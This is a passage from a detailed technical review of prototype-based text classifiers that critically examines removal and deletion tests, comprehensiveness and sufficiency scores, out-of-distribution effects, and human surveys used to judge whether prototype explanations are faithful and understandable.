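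### Prototypes that share a displayed sentence

Prototypes with different vectors can still be represented to users by the same sentences. Without normalised distances, ProtoTEx's twenty prototypes shared the same 17 nearby sentences, so removing one prototype could change the prediction but leave the user with almost the same sentences. With normalisation, the prototypes had 88 different nearby sentences, nearly all of them near only one prototype, and the F1 score rose from 0.69 to 0.75.

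In proto-lm, how often prototypes share a displayed text depends on K, the number of prototypes that training pulls towards each example. Xie and colleagues tried values from 1 to 500 in a network with 1,000 prototypes, and the proportion of prototypes with a unique displayed text was highest at K = 1. Accuracy rose slightly with K, so removing a single prototype is least informative at the most accurate settings. Removing all the prototypes that share a displayed text at once would make more sense, because the user sees them as one reason.

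Because of normalisation, there are two ways to remove a prototype from ProtoTEx, and they can give different results. Setting its weights to zero after normalisation treats the text as if it were at an average distance from that prototype. Deleting the prototype before normalisation changes the average, which changes the contributions of all the other prototypes. In the invented ProtoTEx example from the previous section, the score for "propaganda" was 3.7, of which the distant prototype D contributed 2.1. Setting D's weight to zero lowers the score to 1.6, while deleting D before normalisation lowers it to −0.4. Anyone running a removal test on ProtoTEx would have to specify which method they used.

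### What a drop can prove

When the final layer is a weighted sum, removing a prototype lowers the class score by exactly its contribution. The drop in score is therefore no better evidence of faithfulness than the list of contributions.

The test shows how many prototypes a decision depends on. This isn't obvious from the individual contributions, because it also depends on the predicted class's lead over the other classes. If removing one prototype changes most labels, the network's decisions are fragile, and a short explanation may cover what determined them. A display of five prototypes leaves out most of the reasons if labels stay the same after the top fifty are removed.

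The test does not use the displayed sentence. Replacing the sentence shown for A with a football report would not change any number in the first table. In the first section's network, which reacts only to exclamation marks, removing the top prototypes could change many labels, but the user would still be wrong to think that praise for the food had mattered.

An experiment by Ley and colleagues shows that the removal test depends little on whether prototypes resemble real text. They trained small text-generating models on simple children's stories, then removed either all the prototypes or the residual, which is the part of the computation that the prototypes don't capture. They measured the damage by cross-entropy, which rises as the model gives lower probability to the actual next word.

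| Training | Similarity of prototypes to nearest real contexts | Rise without prototypes | Rise without residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.987 | 8.076 | 0.636 |
| Without the terms that tie prototypes to training text | 0.179 | 7.921 | 0.610 |

In the standard model, removing the prototypes made the actual next word about 3,200 times less likely on average, while removing the residual cut its probability by slightly less than half. Ley and colleagues reasonably conclude that the prototypes account for most of the computation. But the results are almost the same in the second row, where the prototypes are far from any real text, so this test can't show whether nearby training text is a good explanation of a prototype.

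Setting a weight to zero can also create an input that no text could produce. It treats the soup review as infinitely far from A but still very close to B, which is impossible if A and B are near each other. The arithmetic remains correct in a weighted sum, but ProtoryNet processes the similarities with a recurrent network, so its result might partly reflect the strange input.

### The missing controls

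A useful control would remove a random prototype with the same class and weight as the top one, so that the two differ only in their similarity to the text. If removing the random one changed just as many labels, the top prototype would be no better an explanation than any other from its class. This control would reveal the problem in the example of five prototypes against five. Neither Friedrich and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues report one. The least similar prototypes in proto-lm are a poor substitute, because many of them probably belong to a different class.

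A second control, suggested in the previous section, replaces the prototype vector with the displayed sentence's embedding, without retraining. In the first section's worst case, where A's displayed sentence has a similarity of only 0.39 to the soup review, this would reduce A's contribution from 2.0 to about 1.0 and the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.88. Removing A altogether lowers the probability to 0.73, so the sentence would account for about half of A's contribution. If the sentence lay on the same side of the vector as the review, the substitution could increase A's contribution.

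The sarcasm detector makes this substitution during training, replacing each prototype vector with the embedding of the nearest comment in a random tenth of the training data. This alone doesn't show how much the substitution changed the predictions.

Wei and colleagues apply comprehensiveness and sufficiency to sentences of the input rather than to prototypes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) evaluates image classifiers with 22 measures, including the number of active prototypes and the share of zero weights in the final layer. These two measures can reveal an unwieldy explanation, but a network with few prototypes may still display misleading ones.

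The closest thing to a controlled removal test was run on a text generator. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) built a language model whose prototypes control how information passes between words in each layer. They reset one prototype at a time to random values and measured the probability of the words "women" and "girls". Resetting a prototype associated with women lowered the probability of "women" by up to 16.60 per cent. Resetting one associated with men raised it by up to 16.95 per cent, and resetting a gender-neutral control in the same layer had a negligible effect.

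This is better evidence than a drop in a weighted sum, because several more steps of computation separate the prototype from the output, so the result was not certain in advance. But −16.60 per cent was the largest change on any test sentence, and the average was −3.13 per cent. Yordanov and colleagues also chose the control prototype for its neutrality rather than at random. It may be less active, and scrambling it would then have little effect on any word.

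In a larger intervention, Ley and colleagues found 86 prototypes out of 16,384 that favoured sexual vocabulary and subtracted five times their contribution as the model wrote, which goes well beyond removing them. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, another language model's average rating of sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, while its rating of quality stayed at about 1.0. The steady quality suggests that the intervention did not simply damage the model. Suppressing 86 random prototypes just as strongly would show how much of the effect came from the choice of prototypes.

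## Does the explanation identify the words that mattered?

Removing a prototype can't show which words made the encoder place a text near that prototype, and a displayed sentence doesn't identify particular words either.

One remedy is to highlight the words that matched. The word-level version of Proto-Trex compares its prototypes with small groups of words, which Friedrich and colleagues tried choosing in two ways. The first slides a window along the text. The second uses an attention layer to score the words and, for a four-word prototype, keeps the top eight, giving 70 possible groups of four. The attention layer made the network less accurate and tended to pick punctuation and common words such as "the". To explain these choices, Friedrich and colleagues cite earlier research that found the vectors of such words depend especially heavily on context.

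### Deleting words

To test highlighted words, researchers delete them and run the classifier again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined comprehensiveness and sufficiency over words. Both use p, the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the whole text:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the selected words)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(selected words alone)

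Suppose the selected words in the soup review are "wonderful" and "kind". The network gives the whole review a probability of 0.95 for "positive". If the probability falls to 0.55 without the two words, comprehensiveness is 0.40. If the two words alone give a probability of 0.93, sufficiency is 0.02. Either measure can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the probability of the predicted class rose when the words presented as support for it were removed.

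The two measures must add up to 1 in proto-lm's test on prototypes, but they need not when words are deleted, because the encoder processes the words together. Nobody can calculate the result from a list of contributions, so deleting words actually tests the encoder.

*ERASER* also contains seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. DeYoung and colleagues call these passages rationales. They used them to check whether the words that people consider important are the words that a classifier relies on. These are their results for one classifier of film reviews, with four ways of scoring its words:

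| Source of word scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Gradients measure how much a tiny change to a word's vector would change the output. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions for altered copies of the text. The words LIME chose agreed with people's choices only slightly more than random words did, yet deleting them lowered the classifier's confidence the most. The words chosen by attention weights agreed best with people's choices, but deleting them lowered confidence less. DeYoung and colleagues therefore use agreement with human rationales to measure plausibility and deletion to measure faithfulness.

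### People's reasons in Proto-Trex

Friedrich and colleagues computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for Proto-Trex on MovieReview, but the words they deleted were the human rationales. The SBERT network had a comprehensiveness of 0.22 and a sufficiency of −0.08, and the GPT-2 network had 0.12 and 0.02. The negative sufficiency means that the SBERT network was more confident when it saw only the passages people had marked than when it saw the whole review.

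They conclude that the human rationales agree with the network's internal ones and that Proto-Trex networks are "generally faithful classifiers". The first conclusion is reasonable, although a comparison with random words would have made it stronger. The second doesn't follow, because the test didn't use any explanations from Proto-Trex. People chose the words, and the prototypes affected the result only as part of the classifier. An ordinary SBERT classifier without prototypes might score just as well if it also reacted to words of praise and blame.

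The scores also conflict with the other test that Friedrich and colleagues ran. When they removed each network's top prototype, the GPT-2 network lost far more accuracy than the SBERT network, which would make it the more faithful of the two, but by comprehensiveness it is the less faithful. Evidently, the removal test measures how much a network depends on one prototype, while comprehensiveness measures how much it depends on the words that people marked.

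### Choosing words by their effect on similarity

*This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the network to select the words for the explanation. Its classifier is modelled on the sentence-level Proto-Trex, with a frozen encoder, ten prototypes per class and a similarity measure that gives each embedding dimension a learned weight. Each prototype vector used in the computation is the embedding of the sentence displayed to the reader.

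To explain a prediction, the method tries deleting each word of the input separately and measures how similar the remaining text is to the chosen prototypes. It removes the word whose deletion lowers the similarity most, then repeats the search on the shortened text until ten words are gone. The explanation is the smallest set of removed words that accounts for at least 75 per cent of the total fall in similarity.

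Here is an invented example for a longer version of the soup review, "The soup was wonderful and the waiter was kind, though we waited a while for a table":

| Words removed | Similarity | Share of total fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0% |
| wonderful | 0.55 | 42% |
| wonderful, kind | 0.34 | 77% |
| wonderful, kind, soup | 0.28 | 87% |
| All ten | 0.20 | 100% |

The user would see "wonderful" and "kind" highlighted. Searching again after each deletion helps with redundant words: if a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", the second may matter little until the first is gone. But the repeated searches are slow. A 19-word review needs 145 runs of the encoder, because the first round tries 19 deletions, the second 18, and so on down to 10.

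The 75 per cent figure can be misleading. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes ten deletions can erase the similarity between any two sentences. If ten deletions lowered the similarity only from 0.80 to 0.70, the highlighted words would account for 75 per cent of that fall but less than a tenth of the original similarity. The reader would see the same kind of highlighting as if the deletions had erased the similarity completely.

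Deletion can at least expose the first section's network that reacts only to exclamation marks, as long as the search treats punctuation marks as words. It is less suited to features that don't belong to any particular word, such as length, because every deletion shortens the text.

### The comparison with another model

Fanconi and colleagues tested their explanations on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They selected words by each word's effect on the review's similarity to the three prototypes that contributed most. Using three prototypes seems sensible for this network, since removing the top three cut its accuracy from 82.46 to 27.89 per cent. The baseline was a recurrent network that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola designed in 2016, in which one part selects words and another classifies the text from the selected words alone.

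| Model | Comprehensiveness (points) | Sufficiency (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | 52.90 | 2.63 | 82.65 |
| Baseline | 19.12 | 5.81 | 73.84 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap on any of the three measures, although they reflect only the choice of test reviews, not variation between training runs. Deleting the highlighted words lowered the prototype network's confidence by more than half the full scale on average, while keeping only those words barely lowered it. These results are the most direct evidence so far that a text prototype network can identify words that drive its predictions.

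It is much weaker evidence that prototypes explain better than the alternative, because the two rows differ in both the explanation and the model. The less accurate baseline may have been less confident to begin with, which would limit how far its confidence could fall. A classifier that starts at 0.95 can lose up to 95 points, while one that starts at 0.65 can lose only 65.

These measures also suit the baseline poorly. DeYoung and colleagues regard models of this type as faithful by construction, because the classifying part receives only the selected words. They did not compute comprehensiveness or sufficiency for these models. Low comprehensiveness may mean only that the unselected words would have supported the same label.

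Fanconi and colleagues also don't report how many words each model selected, and deleting more words usually does more damage. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* avoids this problem by removing equal numbers of words for each type of explanation. Finally, the prototype method chooses words by deleting them and measuring the effect, which is nearly the same procedure as the test and gives it an advantage over the baseline. A fairer test would keep the prototype network fixed and compare its highlighted words with an equal number chosen by LIME or at random, as in DeYoung and colleagues' table.

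Fanconi and colleagues go further and conclude that only their method shows the "full set" of words behind a prediction, but high comprehensiveness can't establish that. *DMDIntel* (2026), which presents a method for scoring words' influence on large language models, gives a counterexample from posts labelled for hate speech. Integrated Gradients, an older scoring method, caused large drops in accuracy by picking out explicit slurs but overlooked words that mattered through context.

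The test also covered only the words highlighted in the input. Fanconi and colleagues highlight words in the prototype sentence too. They choose these by deleting words from the sentence and measuring how similar the rest is to the input, so the same prototype can have different highlights for different reviews. Prototypes add these highlights to an ordinary list of important words, but the highlights remain untested. One could test them by deleting the highlighted words from the prototype sentence, encoding what is left and checking whether the prediction changes more than it does after random deletions.

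### Texts that nobody would write

Removing "wonderful" and "kind" from the soup review leaves "The soup was and the waiter was", which is unlike anything in the real reviews used to train the classifier. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. Sara Hooker and colleagues objected in 2019 that accuracy might fall on these inputs because they are unusual rather than because they lack the removed information.

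Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, restate the objection. They argue that for a particular trained model, removing the words clearly causes the fall, but the model's response to strange input depends on factors that nobody expects an explanation to reflect, such as the random numbers from which training started. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with the marker that BERT uses for a hidden word. The model has never learned what to predict for that marker alone, so both its answer and the resulting importance score depend largely on chance in training.

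How words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and compared how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa models lost. The models lost the least accuracy when the marker replaced the words or when the attention mechanism ignored them. On film reviews, replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the marker did, and deleting the words lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than hiding them from attention did. There is still no common practice; *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the marker, while *DMDIntel* substitutes blank spaces.

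Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on incomplete texts, so that these are no longer unusual inputs for it. They add a copy of each training text with 50 to 95 per cent of its words removed at random. This reduced accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words. It also lowered many comprehensiveness scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness of the best explanations found by random search fell from 55.78 to 31.62 points.

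That fall suggests that part of the original score came from the model's reaction to unfamiliar input. But the score may also have fallen because a classifier trained on fragments learns to use whatever words remain, so removing the most important ones should affect its predictions less. The lower score may therefore be correct for the new model without showing that the old model's score was wrong.

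Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add two safeguards. They hide anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch, then use a statistical test to check whether the model's internal values for the test texts resemble those for similarly masked validation texts. The test can detect unfamiliar texts, but passing it doesn't prove that a text is familiar. They also count an explanation as faithful only if hiding its words lowers the model's performance more than hiding random ones. Training with hidden words did not reduce ordinary performance across 16 datasets. A conventionally trained RoBERTa model did worse than always guessing the most common class when every word was hidden.

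Hooker and colleagues introduced another remedy, which is to retrain the classifier after deleting the supposedly important words. Madsen and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and measures a different model from the one people use. The same objection applies, less strongly, to their own proposal, which doesn't help with a classifier already trained in the usual way.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, doubt that any of these repairs is enough. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was complete, had lost its highlighted words or consisted only of them. They kept the original classifier's prediction for complete texts and set the confidence for the other two kinds to whatever would give the best score. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89,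 although the predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with this trick, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

Nothing suggests that Fanconi and colleagues' network behaves this way. But Hsia and colleagues show that explanations scoring 0.89 can be no better than those that scored 0.18. Fanconi and colleagues did not train their network on incomplete texts or report the effect of random deletions, so it is unclear how much of their 52.90 points is due to the choice of words. Training on incomplete texts might help less in their network, because the encoder is frozen and only the layers after it could adapt.

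### Matching a prototype with part of a text

A prototype network that compares each prototype with only a few words needs no separate method to find which words matched. *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) is such a classifier. It first measures how similar each prototype is to every short run of words in the text, with runs of five working best. For each prototype, a small network uses these similarities to choose the centre and width of one span. The encoder then processes that span on its own, and the classifier compares the resulting embedding with the prototype. A weighted sum of these span similarities determines the label.

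Because the encoder reads the span separately, the span's embedding can't contain information from the rest of the review, which solves a problem with the word-level version of Proto-Trex. The rest of the review can still influence which span the network chooses. The network also chooses one span for every prototype, and the most accurate version for IMDB film reviews has 40 prototypes, so the three spans that Wei and Zhu display may cover only a small part of what the classifier used.

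A span also leaves some doubt about which of its words mattered. In one negative review, the classifier selected "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" and matched it with a prototype that Wei and Zhu interpret as frustration. The similarity was 0.676 and the weight −0.809, for a contribution of about −0.55. Someone who loved the film could have written the same phrase. The classifier may have responded to "ended up", the length of the film or something else that such phrases shared in the training data.

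Wei and Zhu support their explanations with case studies like this one and with accuracy results. ProtoLens labelled 90.3 per cent of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 87.1 per cent for ProtoryNet. Without the step that keeps prototypes close to training sentences, accuracy fell to 88.6 per cent. They take this drop as evidence that the step matters for interpretability as well as performance, but accuracy doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful. They report no deletion test and no study with users. A deletion test would be easy to run. It would remove the displayed spans, let the network choose new ones, and compare the change in prediction with the change caused by removing random spans of the same length.

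Two of the same researchers did run deletion tests on ProtoSurE, the surrogate that explains large language models by matching whole sentences with prototypes. Wei and colleagues report an average comprehensiveness of 0.235 across four language models and four datasets, compared with 0.164 for Integrated Gradients, the best overall of the four post-hoc methods. ProtoSurE's advantage in sufficiency, where lower is better, was much smaller (0.131 against 0.141). Deleting the sentence that ProtoSurE ranked highest changed the label in 18.7 per cent of cases, compared with 15.8 per cent for Integrated Gradients.

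All the methods explained the same language models, so this comparison is better matched than Fanconi and colleagues'. Deleting whole sentences also leaves a text that someone might have written, which weakens the out-of-distribution objection. But it identifies the evidence less precisely. In Wei and colleagues' illustration, a hotel guest writes in one sentence that the breakfast buffet had only a few cold pastries but the coffee was excellent. The sentence matches a prototype about breakfast and adds 0.45 to the score for "positive". A reader can't tell whether the coffee outweighed the pastries or the network treats any mention of breakfast as praise.

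## Do people see the similarity that the model computes?

Readers can make sense of a prototype explanation only if they see why the displayed sentence counts as similar to their own text. A network calculates that similarity from embeddings, while people compare topic, tone and wording. Hong, Wang and Baek (2023), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectories*, acknowledge that two sentences can have close embeddings but different meanings, and that users may not understand why the network treats them as similar. They surveyed 111 people to test whether ProtoryNet's matches agree with human judgement.

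### How training for a label changes similarity

A sentiment classifier has to separate praise from complaints, but it doesn't need to separate reviews of soup from reviews of car parks. Training can therefore move texts with the same label closer together, even when their subjects differ.

The penalties in proto-lm push especially hard in this direction. For each training text, one penalty grows with the distance to the K farthest prototypes of the text's own class, and another grows as the K nearest prototypes of other classes come closer. In one of Xie and colleagues' settings for film reviews, each class has 700 prototypes and K is 350. Training then pulls a positive review towards the half of the positive prototypes it resembles least and away from the half of the negative prototypes it resembles most, which could well be complaints about the same kind of film.

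Proto-Trex and ProtoTEx pull each text only towards its nearest prototype, so texts on different subjects can gather around different prototypes. The matches can still be hard to follow. Das and colleagues illustrate ProtoTEx with a sentence containing the phrase "overly aggressive or grandstanding", which they classify as propaganda by exaggeration. One of the displayed training sentences calls Paul Manafort, an American political consultant, "Russian", and another contains "witch hunt". All three count as propaganda, but someone who compares their subjects or wording may not see a connection.

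Hong, Baek and Wang (2020) give an example of an odd match in *Interpretable Sequence Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, an early version of the ProtoryNet paper. ProtoryNet matches a sentence by a Starbucks customer, who loves the baristas but dislikes the building's location, with a complaint about a shop's collection of veils and its schedule for alterations. Both customers were partly disappointed, but they were writing about very different things. Hong and colleagues warn users that a prototype is only the closest example and need not have the same meaning.

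An experiment with Proto-Trex shows that two sentences can have a fairly high similarity even when they complain about different things. Users can propose a new sentence for a prototype and state their certainty from 0 to 1. Training then pulls the prototype towards the proposal until their similarity reaches that level. Friedrich and colleagues proposed "They offer a bad service." With a certainty of 0.5, the proposal had no effect because, they explain, any two clearly negative prototypes already have a similarity above 0.5. The network displayed a complaint about delivery, mean people, small portions and high prices. With a certainty of 0.9, the displayed sentence still complained about the food and the "cheesy" entertainment as well as the service.

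These numbers don't show how much of the similarity comes from tone, because all the sentences are also restaurant reviews. Separating tone from topic would require the network's similarity score for a complaint and a compliment about the same dish.

Training for sentiment does not erase the subject altogether. These are three matches from a version of ProtoryNet that Hong and colleagues trained on restaurant reviews from Yelp, with 15 prototypes left after pruning:

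| Sentence in the review | Matched prototype | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| "Average at best" | "Food was terrible" | A negative opinion |
| "Impeccable service, great atmosphere and outstanding food" | "The steak was cooked perfectly and the crabcake was a good size" | Praise, and partly the subject |
| "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" | A complaint about spending "that kind of money" without getting good service | The subject, but not the opinion |

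In the last row, the network matched two sentences about price although they express opposite opinions. The prototype has a sentiment score of 0.028 out of 1, while the sentence matched to it comes from a positive review. A reader who had concluded from the first row that ProtoryNet matches sentences by opinion would be wrong about the last.

### Similarity for a particular task

Fanconi and colleagues provide evidence that a classifier needs a different kind of similarity from the one that a general-purpose encoder provides. Their encoder is frozen, so training can't move the texts. Instead, the network learns a weight wᵢ, never below zero, for each dimension of the embedding. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is then

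sim(u, v) = Σ wᵢuᵢvᵢ / (√Σ wᵢuᵢ² × √Σ wᵢvᵢ²)

If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary cosine similarity. Suppose, to take an invented example, that an embedding has only two dimensions, the first for tone and the second for subject. The table compares two sentences with the soup review, whose embedding is (0.6, 0.8):

| Sentence | Embedding | Similarity with equal weights | Similarity with weights of 1 and 0.1 |
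|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely view from the terrace." | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | 0.70 |
| "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us." | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | −0.70 |

With equal weights, the complaint about soup is the better match because it shares the review's subject. When the subject counts for only a tenth as much as the tone, the compliment about the view is the better match. Both measures correctly calculate similarity from the same embeddings. The dimensions of real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings, so a reader can't tell from the learned weights which features count.

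Fanconi and colleagues compared accuracy with and without learned weights in 16 cases, using four encoders, two datasets and two measures of similarity. The weights improved accuracy in 13 cases, usually by less than two percentage points. On AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, they raised the accuracy of a BERT network with cosine similarity from 78.67 to 86.13 per cent. In the worst case, a network using the encoder MPNet on film reviews, accuracy fell from 81.09 to 79.55 per cent.

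The large gain on AG News suggests that much of the similarity that BERT computes between news stories is unrelated to their topic. The weights may bring this similarity closer to human judgement, because people who compare news stories also pay attention to the topic. For film reviews, the weights could move it further away, because the label depends on opinion and readers may notice plot or genre first.

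Fanconi and colleagues' design would make this easy to test. Since the encoder stays the same, researchers could find sentences for which the weighted and unweighted measures give different prototypes, show people both prototypes and ask which is more similar to the sentence.

### The ProtoryNet survey

Hong and colleagues asked 111 people to choose prototypes themselves. Of these, 69 were technical users recruited at the researchers' own institution, with at least a master's degree and advanced knowledge of recurrent networks. The other 42 were non-technical users from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

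The survey had ten questions about ProtoryNet and ten about ProSeNet, all based on Yelp reviews. Each question showed a text and four options: the prototype that the network had matched with the text, two other prototypes drawn at random, and "None of the above". Participants picked the most appropriate prototype and rated how easy the choice was, from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy).

Both groups agreed with ProtoryNet significantly more often than with ProSeNet, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Participants, especially the technical users, also found the ProtoryNet questions easier. Agreement with ProtoryNet must have been above about 60 per cent, because Hong and colleagues describe an average of around 60 per cent in a second survey as lower. Random guessing among four options would give 25 per cent.

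Hong and colleagues say ProtoryNet did better because it compares single sentences, while ProSeNet compares whole reviews. This is plausible, but it means the survey did not isolate how well either network's similarity matches human judgement. ProSeNet might have done just as well on one-sentence reviews.

The small number of questions is also a limitation. With 111 participants, a significance test can show that people agreed more with ProtoryNet on these questions. But there were only ten questions for each network, so a few unusually clear or confusing ones could have affected the result. A survey of this size could also miss a modest difference between the two groups, so the lack of a significant difference does not establish Hong and colleagues' suggestion that non-technical users understand prototypes equally well.

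### How far sentiment alone could take a participant

The random alternatives are a more serious problem, because they often express the opposite sentiment. For example, the 2020 version, which describes the same design with 58 participants, includes a sample question about the text "It was delicious". The options are "They are great", a remark by someone who did not sign up for a plan and never returned, "Great location but low on amenities", and "None of the above". Only the first is clearly positive, so a participant can choose it without considering whether it has anything to do with food.

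The wording of the question encourages this, since it asks for the sentence with "the most similar sentimental semantics", which many people would take as an instruction to match the sentiment. Someone who compared topics instead might reasonably have answered "None of the above", because "They are great" could refer to a pair of shoes.

The 15 Yelp prototypes listed in the 2023 version allow an estimate of how well this strategy would work. Judging by their sentiment scores, six are positive and nine are negative. If the correct answer is positive and the two alternatives are drawn at random from the other 14, both alternatives are negative 40 per cent of the time, and sentiment alone then gives the answer. If the correct answer is negative, both alternatives are positive 16 per cent of the time.

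A participant who recognised only sentiment could also guess among the options with the right sentiment. Ignoring "None of the above", this participant would choose the network's prototype in 68 per cent of questions with a positive answer and 53 per cent of those with a negative one, or about 60 per cent overall if there were equal numbers of both. An agreement rate slightly above 60 per cent would therefore be weak evidence that people see any similarity beyond sentiment, while a rate of 90 per cent would be much stronger evidence.

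Showing a particular sentence is supposed to give people more specific information about the text than its sentiment, which the label already provides. If people agree with a match only because both sentences are positive, they would accept any other positive sentence too. Matching by sentiment therefore doesn't show that they have understood the network correctly, even though sentiment is what it classifies.

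The ease ratings have the same weakness. A question is easiest when two of the three sentences are obviously wrong, so a high rating may reflect poor alternatives more than a close match.

### Finding the wrong match

In another part of the survey, Hong and colleagues tested whether people could use prototypes to find errors. They randomly assigned each participant to ProtoryNet or ProSeNet and explained how that network makes predictions. Participants then saw three reviews that the network had misclassified and tried to identify the inappropriate prototype. Hong and colleagues had agreed on the correct answers among themselves, and these later matched the most common responses.

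Both groups were more accurate with ProtoryNet, but the difference was significant only for technical users. With ProSeNet, the two groups did about equally well.

This task is closer to what an auditor would do, but participants could sometimes solve it without comparing any sentences. In a sample question from the 2020 version, ProtoryNet wrongly classifies a complaint about a car repair as positive. The question lists three prototypes with sentiment scores of 0.005, 0.198 and 0.683. Scores near 1 are positive, so participants could tell from the scores alone that only the third prototype could have pushed the prediction in the wrong direction. In this case the sentences also support that answer, since the network had matched "Unbelievable!" with "but eh".

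The ProSeNet question about the same review is much more confusing. The three prototypes are long reviews of other businesses, and one that begins "Exceeded my expectations!" is labeled "Negative". Participants had learned to add the contributions of positive prototypes and subtract those of negative ones. Here that gives 0.57 − 0.32 − 0.54 = −0.28, which means a negative prediction, but the prediction shown in the question is positive.

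The "Negative" label may be a misprint, or prototypes that participants didn't see may have changed the result. Either way, someone who applied the rule correctly would have had trouble with this question. If the other two ProSeNet questions were similar, the comparison is weak evidence of which kind of prototype is easier to check.

### Matching whole reviews

In their second survey, Hong and colleagues showed people four reviews. For each review, people chose the correct sequence of prototypes, one per sentence, from four options. They randomly assigned participants to a network with 15 prototypes or one with 100. After they excluded people who gave incomplete answers or spent less than a minute on the four questions, 37 participants remained.

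Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether the number of prototypes affects human understanding. With fewer prototypes, each sentence tends to lie farther from its nearest prototype, so the match may be less obvious. But the prototypes also differ more from one another, so the wrong ones are easier to rule out.

Participants chose the correct sequence about 60 per cent of the time, averaged over both networks, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Hong and colleagues suggest that the result was lower than in the first survey because people had to judge several prototypes at once. But with about 18 people for each network, one person's answer changes the result for a question by more than five percentage points, so the survey could detect only a large effect of the number of prototypes.

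Participants could also have found some of the correct sequences by following the sentiment. For the review that begins "I used to LOVE this place", the correct sequence is "I love this place" followed by three complaints. If no other option had that pattern, a participant could have chosen correctly without checking the individual matches.

### A stricter test

A better survey would draw the alternatives from the same class as the correct answer. For example, ProtoryNet matches the sentence "Impeccable service, great atmosphere and outstanding food" to the prototype about the steak and crabcake. If the alternatives are "Food was terrible" and "I won't be going back", almost everyone will choose the steak prototype. If they are "I love this place" and a compliment about the biggest breakfast in Pittsburgh, many people might prefer "I love this place". ProtoryNet computes the same similarity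 in both cases, but only the second question tests whether people see it.

Some alternatives should also share the text's subject but have the opposite label, such as a complaint about the service and atmosphere. If people consistently preferred these, it would show that they and the network rely on different features of the text. Reporting how often people choose "None of the above" would also be useful, since a person may pick the best of three poor matches without finding it convincing.

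Multiple-choice questions show only whether people agree with the network's top match. For a fuller comparison, researchers could ask people to rate the similarity of many pairs of sentences, as others have done with image networks, and calculate the rank correlation between these ratings and the network's similarity scores. The correlation is 1 if people and the network put the pairs in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

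Ranks are safer to compare with human ratings than similarity values are, because each network has its own scale. At a distance of 2, ProSeNet's formula gives a similarity of 0.02 and ProtoryNet's gives 0.82. Neither value can be compared directly with a person's rating of 3 out of 4, for example.

Researchers would have to calculate the correlation separately for each class. In this invented example, a network and a group of people rank six sentences by their similarity to the soup review:

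| Sentence | Label | Network's rank | People's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What a view!" | positive | 1 | 3 |
| "Great place for a birthday." | positive | 2 | 2 |
| "Tasty soup and a friendly waiter." | positive | 3 | 1 |
| "Nowhere to park." | negative | 4 | 6 |
| "The music was far too loud." | negative | 5 | 5 |
| "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude." | negative | 6 | 4 |

Within each class, the network ranks the sentences in exactly the opposite order from people, so the rank correlation is −1. The correlation over all six sentences looks moderate, at 0.54, but it is positive only because people and the network both put praise before complaints. For a review about soup and a waiter, the explanation a user would see is "What a view!"

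People also disagree with each other, so even a good network can't be expected to reach a correlation of 1. Several people should rate each pair, because the correlation between their ratings would give a realistic target. Measuring the same encoder before and after training on the labels would also help, since a fall in the correlation would show that training had moved the network's similarity away from human judgement.

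Xie and colleagues used data that would suit such a test, but for a different purpose. BIOSSES contains 100 pairs of sentences from biomedical publications, each rated by five experts from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (equivalent in meaning). They trained proto-lm, with 25 prototypes, to predict the ratings and measured the average squared error:

| Underlying language model | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
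|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| BioGPT | 1.16 | 1.08 |

Xie and colleagues call these results competitive, although the error was higher with prototypes for both models. The difference for PubMedBERT (0.18) was slightly larger than the variation between proto-lm's runs (0.14), while the difference for BioGPT (0.08) was slightly smaller than that variation (0.10). None of the models was very accurate. A squared error of 1.32 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.15 points on a scale that spans only four points. If the experts' ratings were spread evenly over that scale, always predicting the average would give a squared error of about 1.33.

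The experiment shows how well proto-lm can learn to predict human ratings, but not whether the similarities it computes agree with those ratings. A network could predict the ratings well by comparing each pair with prototypes that readers would find quite unlike it. To test the computed similarities, one could use a proto-lm classifier trained for an ordinary task to encode the two sentences of each BIOSSES pair separately, then correlate their similarity with the experts' ratings.

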